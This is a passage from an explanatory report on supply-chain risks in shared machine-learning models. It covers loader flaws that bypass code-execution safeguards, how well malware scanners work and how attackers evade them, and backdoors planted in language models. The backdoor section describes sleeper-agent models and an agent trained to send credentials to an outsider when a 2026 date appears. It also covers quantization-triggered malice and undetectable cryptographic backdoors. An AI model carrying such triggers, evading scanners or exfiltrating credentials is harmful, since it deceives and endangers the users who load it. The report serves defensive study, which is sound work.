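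Another flaw in Transformers let a model's configuration file override a user's refusal to run code supplied with the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in how version 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. Transformers read the value of trust_remote_code, the setting that permits such code to run, from the model's own configuration file and used that value in a later step instead of the user's choice.

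Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, made its permission check inside the function that downloads a model, according to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an advisory in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. Diffusers didn't call that function when a user loaded a copy already on their disk, so it skipped the check. When a user combined a model with a processing script from a second repository, Diffusers checked the first repository's files but ran the second's.

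Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, describes two related flaws that Zafran Security reported. The first was an error in how Diffusers built a file name, which made it look for and run a file that the custom-code check did not cover. The second arose because Diffusers fetched the configuration once to check it and again to load the model, so an attacker could add malicious code in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests. The owner of a popular repository could catch some users by switching the configuration back and forth. On 1 May, Hugging Face released Diffusers 0.38.0, which runs the check at the point where the library loads any Python file.

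CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (September 2026) described a milder problem. For one kind of custom file, Transformers saved the attacker's code to the user's disk before asking for permission. It did not run the code unless the user agreed. But the file stayed on disk even if the user refused, and Transformers might use it when later loading a trusted model. Hugging Face had not issued a patch when the notice appeared.

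These are all ordinary programming mistakes, and similar ones occur in software unrelated to AI. Because trust_remote_code does not isolate the repository's code, the library has to check the setting on every path that could lead to that code. Developers keep adding paths, which makes these mistakes hard to avoid.

### What the safer formats can express

Another way to stop a model file from running code is to use a format that cannot express harmful instructions. Digregorio and colleagues compared the main frameworks' formats by what a file can contain and whether it restores a complete model or only the weights. The table shows part of their comparison, with GGUF and Safetensors added.

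| Format or mode | What a file can express | Could loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Any Python object, through calls to any function that Python can import | Yes, by design |
| Pickle with PyTorch's weights_only | Arrays of numbers, simple values and calls to a short list of approved functions | Only through a flaw in the restricted loader |
| Keras with safe_mode on | Weights, and a description of the model that names a Python class or function for each part | Yes, if the checks on those names have gaps |
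| Skops | Weights, and a tree of Python types, methods and functions | Yes, if the checks have gaps or the user approves a harmful type |
| ONNX | Weights, and a graph of predefined mathematical operations | Unlikely, unless the user adds operations from outside libraries |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and a chat template | Yes, if a program runs the template without a sandbox |
| Safetensors | Named arrays of numbers and some descriptive text | No, the format has no instructions |

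Any program that reads files can have bugs, so even the last row doesn't guarantee safety. But independent auditors have examined Safetensors, as Kellas and colleagues note, and the format has so few features that an attacker has little to exploit.

A "safe" weights file makes the whole model safe only if the model's code also comes from a trustworthy source. A Safetensors file holds the numbers but not the calculation that uses them. For a standard design, the calculation comes from a library such as Transformers, which the user has already decided to trust. For an unusual design, it comes from custom loading code in the same repository as the weights, where an attacker can still put malicious code. PyTorch's weights_only setting has the same limit.

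ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a compromise that describes a model's calculation using only operations from a fixed list. The developers of scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, call it the most secure way to save a model. But they recommend it only for running a finished model, not for training it further, and many scikit-learn models can't be expressed in it. Kellas and colleagues add that attackers could abuse some ONNX operations in particular settings, though nobody has observed a real attack.

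### The flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models, try to store a complete model in one file without the dangers of pickle. Both describe the model in JSON, a text format that holds data and can't execute code. Keras's *safe_mode* setting, on by default, also blocks Python code embedded in a model. Skops shows users any type it doesn't recognise and loads the model only if they approve.

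Digregorio and colleagues studied the source code of both libraries and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each. All six let a malicious model file run an attacker's commands.

To rebuild a model from JSON, Keras reads the name of each part, imports the Python class with that name, and calls it with the settings in the file. Pickle does much the same with GLOBAL and REDUCE. If the library accepts any name, someone who writes a JSON file can call any function, just as someone who writes a pickle can.

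Keras checked names too loosely, so a file could present an ordinary Python function as a layer of the network. The developers responded by restricting imports to a set of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then showed that Keras itself contains functions an attacker could misuse, including one that turns safe_mode off. The third flaw was simple to exploit because Keras silently ignored the safe_mode setting when loading models in its older file format.

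Two of the Skops flaws arose because Skops showed the user one part of the description for approval but used a different part to decide what to call, so a harmful function could appear under an innocent name. The remaining flaw was in the feature that writes a model card. If the file was not in Skops format, whatever its extension, this feature fell back on a pickle-based loader without telling the user.

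Developers fixed all six, although Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe_mode as a security boundary. The risk comes from Keras's flexibility rather than from JSON, because Keras has to support model structures that its developers did not anticipate. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, also saves them as JSON, but their general structure is fixed and the library already contains the code for it. An XGBoost file only has to supply values, so it has no reason to name a function.

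### How much users trust the settings

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. They did not tell the participants that the survey was about security. Each participant saw short scripts that load a shared model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running them.

For Keras, the average rose from 4.5 with safe_mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number who worried that the model might run arbitrary code fell from 44 of the 53 to 8, 4 of whom were cybersecurity specialists. For PyTorch, the average rose less, from 5.9 to 7.0 with weights_only on.

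Some increase is reasonable, since safe_mode does block the easiest attack, but the researchers worry that users trust it too much. The answers about the settings that offer no protection may be more revealing. While 83 per cent worried about arbitrary code with safe_mode off, only 53 per cent did with weights_only off, although PyTorch then loads unrestricted pickle and is at least as dangerous. The names are one likely reason, since "safe_mode=False" sounds like a warning and "weights_only=False" sounds like a request for a more complete download. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

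### Is pickle disappearing?

In March 2025, 44.9 per cent of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3 per cent of a later sample. The two studies counted different things, so the lower figure does not by itself show that pickle use collapsed in little more than a year.

Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues used nearly the same threshold but included only repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, so their results describe new models rather than all models in use. Of the 10,023 repositories that qualified, 929 held pickle files. Developers of new models have largely moved away from pickle, but people still download older models that use it.

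The studies also identified pickle files slightly differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. Qin and colleagues started with extensions too, but they tested the doubtful files and excluded 580 that didn't need pickle. Relying on extensions alone would make the earlier figure somewhat too high, though hardly by enough to explain the gap. Part of the gap may also come from the kinds of models people now publish, as many new repositories are GGUF conversions of language models.

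In a sample of new repositories, more than nine in ten have no pickle files, which is hard to reconcile with Siddiq and colleagues' claim that developers rarely adopt safer formats at scale. Their claim fits older models better. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles, and people downloaded repositories with only pickle models over 400 million times a month. Repositories that offered both pickle and Safetensors versions had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but we can't tell which version people loaded. Some newer models also use pickle, and the most popular pickle file in the newer sample had 7.2 million downloads a month.

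### Loading a model and installing a package

Ordinary software packages can run an attacker's code too. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, which is how recent variants of the Shai-Hulud worm started. A Python package runs its code when a program imports it. A malicious package can therefore do anything that a malicious pickle can.

People may be less careful with models than with packages. Many companies have rules about which packages their staff may use, and a model can get past those rules if people think of it as data. Mascellino reports that Zafran Security attributed the Diffusers flaws to people and programs treating the contents of a model repository as passive when some of them can execute. The survey offers some support, as nearly half of the participants did not mention code execution when they saw a script that loads unrestricted pickle. But nobody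 asked them the same question about installing a package, so we don't know whether they would have been more careful with one. The victims of the LiteLLM and npm attacks knew they were installing software, and that did not protect them.

A firmer difference is that users can usually refuse to run code from a model's publisher, but they can't use a package without running its code. People want a package for its code, so they can only choose whom to trust. Most models don't need their own code. More than 98 per cent of Hugging Face repositories have no custom loading code, and anyone who publishes weights for a standard design can use a format that contains no executable instructions.

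## How many malicious models are there, and can scanners find them?

Published counts of malicious models on Hugging Face range from 5 to more than 50,000. People have counted different things in different kinds of file. Nearly all of them relied on a *model scanner*, a tool that inspects model files for signs of malicious code, so the scanner's mistakes affect their counts.

### The counts so far

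For *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli loaded 12,973 model files from Hugging Face in an isolated container and recorded what each one did. They judged 14 malicious. Nine of those opened a *reverse shell*, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The other five did things like list the files in a folder or print "pwnd!", which suggested to the researchers that someone was trying out the technique.

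*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a scanner named MalHug, which the researchers ran at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. In just over three months, MalHug checked more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and found 91 malicious models and 9 datasets with malicious loading scripts.

The largest figure comes from Protect AI, a security company whose scanner Hugging Face runs on uploads. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*.

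Ali and Case ran their detection tool, ModelShield, on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and confirmed 41 as malicious. They found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. By 19 August they had checked another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones.

The most recent count is the smallest. Düzgün scanned the whole hub on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious repositories among the 226,310 that held GGUF files. Those five had been downloaded 2,428 times. According to the article, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, although the headline calls the downloads "victims".

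| Source | Period | Examined | What counted | Found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 2024 | 12,973 model files | Suspicious actions during loading, confirmed by hand | 14 | 108 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2024, three months | 705,000 models | Code that matched malicious patterns | 91 | 13 |
| Protect AI | Up to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Unsafe or suspicious features | 51,700 | 3,700 |
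| Ali and Case | March to May 2026 | 105,000 uploads | Harmful actions during loading or use | 41 | 39 |
| Ali and Case | Up to August 2026 | 224,164 models | The same | 105 | 47 |
| Düzgün | 26 November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | Hidden instructions or programs in GGUF files | 5 | 0.15 |

### Why the rates differ so much

Protect AI's rate is nearly 100 times that of Ali and Case and almost 300 times that of Zhao and colleagues, because its scanner flags any ability to run code as unsafe, "regardless of intent". It ignores intent because attackers can make a harmful payload look innocent. The company's public database labels models safe, unsafe or suspicious, and people can dispute a finding, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*.

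Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of their models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 (5.7 per cent), not far from Protect AI's 3.7 per cent. Ali and Case then checked the flagged models by hand and confirmed 8 as malicious. So even within the same set of models, about 70 times as many were flagged as suspicious as were confirmed malicious.

Few of the models labelled "malicious" were attacks. Of the 41 models that Ali and Case list, 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (for *proof of concept*, a harmless demonstration that an attack works) in their names, and three accounts published 19 of them. Protect AI rewards people who report flaws in model files, which may explain some of these uploads. When Ali and Case found the models, 35 of the 41 had no downloads, and the most downloaded, with 192, was a proof of concept.

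Ali and Case classify only two of the 41 as real malware. One opened a reverse shell. The other collected details about the machine, including its list of user accounts, and sent them to outside addresses. Their later scan found two more, for a total of four in about 329,000 models, or roughly one in 80,000.

File formats also explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues looked for malicious code in pickle files and Keras models, and considered GGUF safe. ModelShield's list of supported formats does not include GGUF. Düzgün searched only GGUF files, looking for chat templates that add hidden instructions and programs stored in parts of the file that loaders never read. Düzgün's rate was 2.2 per 100,000 repositories that held GGUF files, about 14 times the rate for the whole hub.

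Düzgün also counted only what was online on one day. Two days earlier, Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories of the AI agent that published a fake Llama model. Ali and Case examined models soon after upload, so their 41 include 12 that had disappeared by September. The other 29 were still online, including one of the two real pieces of malware, which Hugging Face had flagged. A search for malicious pickle files in November would therefore probably have found many more than five.

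### Malicious packages

Security companies also report very different counts of malicious packages. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* reports more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025 across npm, PyPI, two other registries and Hugging Face. ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 that year, 90 per cent of them on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

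Mass publishing explains part of the gap. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that a single account uploaded more than 150,000 of the malicious packages Sonatype counted, a third of the total, within days. Those uploads reflect one person's script more than the danger to users. For the first quarter of 2026, Sonatype (2026) counted only 21,764 new malicious packages, less than a fifth of the previous year's pace.

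The term "malicious package" covers both packages created for an attack and legitimate packages with a hijacked release. For example, ReversingLabs says the Shai-Hulud worm compromised more than 1,000 legitimate npm packages in 2025.

Counts also depend on where people look. By 13 May 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm and 12 on PyPI. At about the same time, OpenSourceMalware, a threat database, listed 146,237 for npm and 10,940 for PyPI. AWS's low PyPI count must mainly reflect how little it searched there.

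These lists overlap, so adding them together would count some entries more than once. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) pools reports from many contributors in a public collection. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that several contributors may report the same package, and that the collection has a folder for reports that turned out to be wrong. When GitHub began importing the collection, more than half of each month's new npm reports had originally come from GitHub.

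PyPI allows the fairest comparison with Hugging Face, because it also publishes how many new projects it receives. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects in 2025 and handled more than 2,000 malware reports. ReversingLabs detected 891 malicious packages on PyPI that year, down from 1,575 in 2024.

| Platform and period | New projects or models | What counted | Number | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
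| PyPI, 2025 | 130,000 | Malware reports to the registry | 2,000 | 1,540 |
| PyPI, 2025 | 130,000 | Packages that ReversingLabs detected | 891 | 690 |
| Hugging Face, March to August 2026 | 329,164 | Models that ModelShield detected | 146 | 44 |
| Hugging Face, March to August 2026 | 329,164 | Real malware among those | 4 | 1.2 |

By these figures, malicious uploads were 15 to 35 times as common on PyPI. The ratio is rough because several reports to PyPI may concern one package, and some of the 891 may be hijacked releases of older packages rather than new projects. Hugging Face also receives huge numbers of converted copies and abandoned experiments, which lower its rate without reducing the risk to users.

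Absolute numbers avoid this last problem. Ali and Case checked about 2,200 models a day, close to the hub's recent daily growth, so they probably saw most new models. They found malicious models at a rate of about 360 a year. JFrog's 2026 report gives a similar figure, 495, according to The New Stack's *JFrog report recaps a tumultuous year in supply chain security* (2026). ReversingLabs' counts for 2025 were 891 on PyPI and about 9,000 on npm.

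According to these figures, people find fewer malicious models than malicious packages, even though Hugging Face receives several times as many new repositories as PyPI receives new projects. This does not show that a model is safer to download than a package. Nobody has counted the victims of either, and the searches for malicious models looked for harmful code or hidden instructions, not for harmful behaviour learned in training.

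### How scanners decide

The simplest scanners check the functions that a pickle file imports against a list. ModelScan uses a *denylist* of forbidden functions, Fickling uses an *allowlist* of permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. A denylist misses any dangerous function it omits, and an allowlist flags every harmless function that nobody has added.

Neither kind of list distinguishes between harmful and harmless uses of the same function. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use it to reach a forbidden function, but YOLO, a popular family of models for recognising objects in images, needs it to load normally. Qin and colleagues found that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged a harmless YOLO model because it used getattr.

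A second approach is to trace the file's instructions without executing the risky ones. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, lets the framework find the pickle instructions as usual, then works through them in a simulated pickle machine. When it reaches a call to a function not known to be safe, it puts a placeholder on the stack instead of making the call and records which later instructions use the placeholder. It discards every step unconnected to such a call, which shortens the trace from 2,995 steps to 404 on average.

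A language model checks whether what remains looks like the normal rebuilding of a model. For one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two, which imported eval, a function that executes text as Python code, and called it on text from the attacker.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. The researchers normally use a version of DeepSeek-V4. When they replaced it with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of 92 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. The attack failed when the researchers tried it, but they describe the test as preliminary.

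ModelShield loads the model, gives it made-up input, and records each request to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. A framework itself makes thousands of these requests, so ModelShield tags each one with the step that caused it. It then compares the sequence with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. To match the pattern for stealing a private SSH key over an ordinary connection, a program must open the key, read it, connect to an outside address, and send roughly as much data as it read.

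Casey and colleagues' earlier tool flagged files based on single actions, and 72 of the 86 files it flagged were harmless. The only network connections those 72 files opened were from the machine to itself.

Because it watches what a model does, ModelShield takes about 12 seconds to check a typical model, while the list-based scanners take less than 3. Still, one copy can check about 4,900 models a day, roughly twice the number added to Hugging Face daily. Its more serious weakness is that it detects only what happens during the test. It will miss malicious code that waits for a particular date or input, or that works only on Windows.

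### How well they do

Ali and Case ran the scanners on their 41 malicious models and on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Qin and colleagues used a larger set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, which included nearly all of the files from Kellas and colleagues.

| Scanner | Caught of the 41 | False alarms, Ali and Case (252 harmless files) | False alarms, Qin and colleagues (959 harmless files) |
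|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 6% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 6% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 80% | 100% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 36% | not tested |
| ModelShield | 100% | 0% | not tested |
| DITTO | not tested | not tested | 0.7% |

ModelShield automatically scores 100 per cent in the first column because that column covers only malicious models it found, so the score doesn't show how many it misses. In the 10,000-model sample, it detected only 5 of the 8 malicious models. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading program before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

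The low scores for ModelScan and PickleScan are partly to be expected too, because many of the uploaders were trying to get past them. Some put "modelscan-bypass" or "picklescan-bypass" in the model's name. Of the 84 older malicious files, ModelScan caught 75 and PickleScan caught 79. A new attack from someone who has studied the scanners will probably look more like the group of 41, while a careless copy of an old attack will look more like the group of 84.

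Fickling's 80 per cent means very little, because it also flags almost every harmless file. The two studies also disagree about how many malicious files it catches. Ali and Case report that it caught only 2 of the 84, whereas Qin and colleagues report that it missed about 1 per cent of a set containing mostly the same files. Different versions of Fickling, or different ways of treating files that made it crash, could explain the disagreement.

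ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious. Ali and Case argue that none of these misses was an error of judgment. In 23 cases the code ran but did nothing harmful, usually just printing text, and one file was not malicious at all. Their defence is fair for those 24 files but less convincing for the nine that needed Windows or a package missing from the test machine, since a victim's machine might have either.

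DITTO has the best overall result. It missed none of the 92 malicious files and raised 20 false alarms over three runs, an average of about seven per run. In 7 of the 20, the language model described the file as harmless but labelled it malicious. In the other 13, it had too little information and labelled the file malicious as a precaution. Because 92 files is a small sample, DITTO's true miss rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, by a common rule of thumb.

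Attackers can get past a list-based scanner by calling a dangerous function that isn't on its list, or by packaging the file so that the framework can open it but the scanner can't. Ali and Case tested published examples of both. Of the 15 substituted functions, ModelScan caught 7, PickleScan 11, ModelAudit 14 and Fickling all 15. Unusual packaging worked better, and none of the four scanners caught more than 5 of 10 examples. ModelShield caught every one, because neither trick changes what the code ultimately does to the machine.

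The real malware that opened a reverse shell used unusual packaging. ModelShield detected it after it had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. None of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Its weights file was about 10 kilobytes, while the model it claimed to be needs roughly 300 megabytes, so even a simple check of the file size would have shown something odd.

### Hugging Face's labels

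Most users never run a scanner themselves and see only the label on the model's page. Hugging Face scans models with PickleScan, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and the label shows the most severe result.

Digregorio and colleagues tested these labels, with Hugging Face's permission, by uploading working exploits for the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops, several weeks after the flaws became public. Three exploits received the label "Unsafe". A fourth received no label because JFrog's scan never finished.

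The remaining two were Skops files. None of the four scanners supported that format, so none could check the files for this kind of attack. PickleScan returned "not a pickle", JFrog returned "not a model", and the other two reported no issue. Hugging Face combined these results into the label "Safe". The lack of support is harder to excuse because Skops came from Hugging Face itself.

PickleScan also relied on the file's extension. It flagged a malicious pickle with a name ending in ".pkl", but when the researchers changed the ending to ".skops", it classified the same file as "not a pickle".

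Harmless models are also labelled unsafe. Harmless Keras models received "Unsafe" if they contained a Lambda layer, which can hold any Python function. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files from popular new repositories, of which 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. By contrast, when Ali and Case scanned their 41 malicious models, Hugging Face had flagged only 6 of them and some of the files in a seventh.

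Every "unsafe" label on these popular models was wrong, and a user who avoided everything marked "caution" would have missed out on a third of the files. Yet 39 of the 53 experienced participants in Digregorio and colleagues' survey said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that runs scanners, like Hugging Face. A separate label for files that no scanner could read would at least keep unchecked files from being marked "Safe".

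### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose that people upload 105,000 pickle files, that 41 are malicious, and that a scanner catches all 41. If it also flags 0.7 per cent of the harmless files, as DITTO did, the number of false alarms is

0.007 × (105,000 − 41) ≈ 735

and the share of alerts that are real is

41 ÷ (41 + 735) ≈ 0.053, or about 1 in 19.

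PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1 per cent) in one of Qin and colleagues' tests. At that rate, it would raise about 26,000 false alarms, and only 1 alert in about 640 would be real. JFrog advertises that its scanner eliminates 96 per cent of the false positives that scanners raise on Hugging Face. Eliminating 96 per cent of these 26,000 would leave about 1,050, or 26 for every malicious file.

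The example assumes that error rates from a test set also hold for ordinary uploads. This probably overstates PickleScan's error rate, because Hugging Face had either mislabelled the 706 test models or returned no valid result for them. On the 252 harmless files in Ali and Case's test, PickleScan's false-alarm rate was about 6 per cent, which would give about 6,700 false alarms in the example.

It also assumes that every upload is one pickle file. Only 9.3 per cent of the popular new repositories in Qin and colleagues' study contained pickles. If that share held for all uploads, a scanner with DITTO's accuracy would raise about 70 false alarms, counting one file per repository, and three in eight alerts would be real. But the repositories with pickles held about ten each, so counting every file separately would bring the number of false alarms back to roughly 700.

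Finally, the example counts all 41 models as worth finding. Someone who cares only about the two real pieces of malware would have to go through 776 alerts to find them.

For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04 per cent, or one harmless file in 2,560. A test on 959 harmless files is too small to show that a scanner is this accurate, because one false alarm would mean a rate of 0.1 per cent. ModelShield's perfect score is even weaker evidence, because it comes from only 252 files.

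Of the 565 models flagged in Ali and Case's sample of 10,000, 8 were malicious, or about 1 in 71. The researchers could check that many flagged models by hand. At the same flagging rate, a hub that gains 2,200 models a day would have to check more than 120 a day, most of them false alarms.

The same scanner would be right more often when it flagged a package, because a larger share of packages are malicious. If it caught all 891 malicious packages among PyPI's 130,000 new projects and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 900 false alarms, so about half of its alerts would be real. Actual package scanners may not be that accurate. PyPI handled 66 per cent of its malware reports within four hours and 92 per cent within a day, which would be much harder if only 1 report in 71 were real.

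## Can a model do harm when no hidden code runs?

Hugging Face's scanners look for code that attacks the user's machine. A model without such code can pass every scan and still do harm through what it writes. Someone may have trained the harmful behaviour into its weights, or added an instruction to its chat template that the user never sees. Ordinary programs have configuration files somewhat like a chat template, but nothing like learned weights.

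### How a backdoor gets into the weights

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model produce an output the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a style of writing or a date. For a model that recognises images, it can be a small checkerboard in the corner of a picture (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023, *Balancing Transparency and Risk*). A backdoor in a summariser of medical notes might make it leave out drug allergies.

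An attacker can teach a model such a rule by adding examples to its training data that pair the trigger with the output the attacker wants. This is called *data poisoning*. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers, because much training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can also fine-tune a finished model on poisoned examples and share the result as a derivative model.

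Researchers have known about the danger for more than a decade. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a particular input sequence. Others extended it to image recognition and, by 2020, to language. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes language models that were helpful during testing but turned harmful when the prompt gave a certain year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a year in a prompt looks harmless, so these models pass standard safety tests.

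### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models seem fairly safe, because most attackers could not plant enough text to make up even 0.1 per cent of their data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

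The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 *tokens* (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

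The planted rule was to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by *perplexity*, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 420,000 of the largest model's training tokens, which numbered about 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent of the total.

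The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other tests. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when it saw the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference in the second test.

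Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to an attacker, because users would notice it immediately. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviour would take more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at this early stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they kept training Pythia on clean text, the language-switching rule gradually weakened. Their results show that a larger training set doesn't make the poisoned documents less effective, but not that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot.

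### From gibberish to useful attacks

Later researchers planted behaviour that an attacker might want. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that the poisoned one had a 2026 date in its system instructions and one extra action, which sent credentials to an outsider. After training, the agent sent credentials only when the date was in 2026. Nobody has to type a trigger like this, because the date will reach 2026 on its own.

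In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One type of backdoor needed no special word, because any discussion of Elon Musk made the model write negatively about him. But planting a backdoor didn't always work. The strongest attempt to make a 4-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests succeeded only 22 per cent of the time, and an attempt to give the 70-billion-parameter model a negative tone succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

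The trigger can also be something a user does to the model. *You Are the Trigger* cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. *Mind the Gap* describes models that behave well at full precision but become malicious when someone quantizes them to GGUF. The attack exploits the rounding errors that quantization introduces. In tests on three language models, quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. The person who converts such a model may not know about the attack, and testing only the original would not reveal it.

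### Why reading the weights doesn't help

A model with a backdoor has the same number of weights as a clean one, but with somewhat different values, so the file contains no added part that looks suspicious.

Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of their models. Removing half of the *attention heads*, the components that relate words to one another, reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from about 21 to 10 per cent. It also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter. The backdoor that gave answers a negative tone was much harder to remove. When the researchers deleted 90 per cent of a model, its knowledge score fell to the level of guessing, but the backdoor worked better than before.

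Researchers can partly decode a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break this activity into separate features, to models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. The researchers also knew the trigger in advance, which someone who downloads a model does not.

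### A backdoor that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain a backdoor that no practical test would reveal.

Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts loan applications into those to approve (1) and those to refuse (−1). Honest training would produce a classifier h. A dishonest company instead produces another classifier, g, together with a secret key. With the key, it can take any application x and compute a very similar application x′ that gets the opposite answer:

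g(x′) = −g(x)

The company could then sell this service to applicants, who might need to change only the last digits of the loan amount. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell g from h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the bank can examine. If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the company can backdoor any classifier, provided secure digital signatures exist. The altered model checks whether small details of the application make up a valid signature, which only someone with the key can produce. The bank can't find any application for which the altered and original models give different answers.

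The stronger version applies even if the bank has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers *random Fourier features*, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen functions before learning from them, and networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training method except that it chooses the random numbers dishonestly. They look random to anyone without the key, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For random Fourier features, the problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For networks with a single hidden layer, the problem is to find a hidden group of points that are all linked to one another in a random graph.

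The version of the theorem for banks that see only a model's answers doesn't rule out detection by people who download a model, because they have its weights. The stronger version applies to people with the weights, but it covers only two designs, both far simpler than the language models on Hugging Face. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether the method extends to other popular training algorithms. The stronger version also doesn't cover data poisoning, which they think would probably leave detectable traces. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that the backdoors people plant in practice are undetectable.

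### Poisoned data can't hide a cryptographic secret

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can closely approximate the rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor, given as many labelled examples as the attacker used to plant it. The proof assumes that the attacker can influence training only through examples labelled according to that rule. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the defender can run the same training on their own labelled examples and get a model that responds to nearly the same inputs. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

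However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and usually nobody has any. Kaneko also proves nothing about the easier task of detecting whether a backdoor exists. The result applies better to an outsider who poisons an honest developer's data than to a dishonest publisher on Hugging Face, who can choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly. Such a publisher could still, in principle, hide a backdoor cryptographically.

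### What current detectors find

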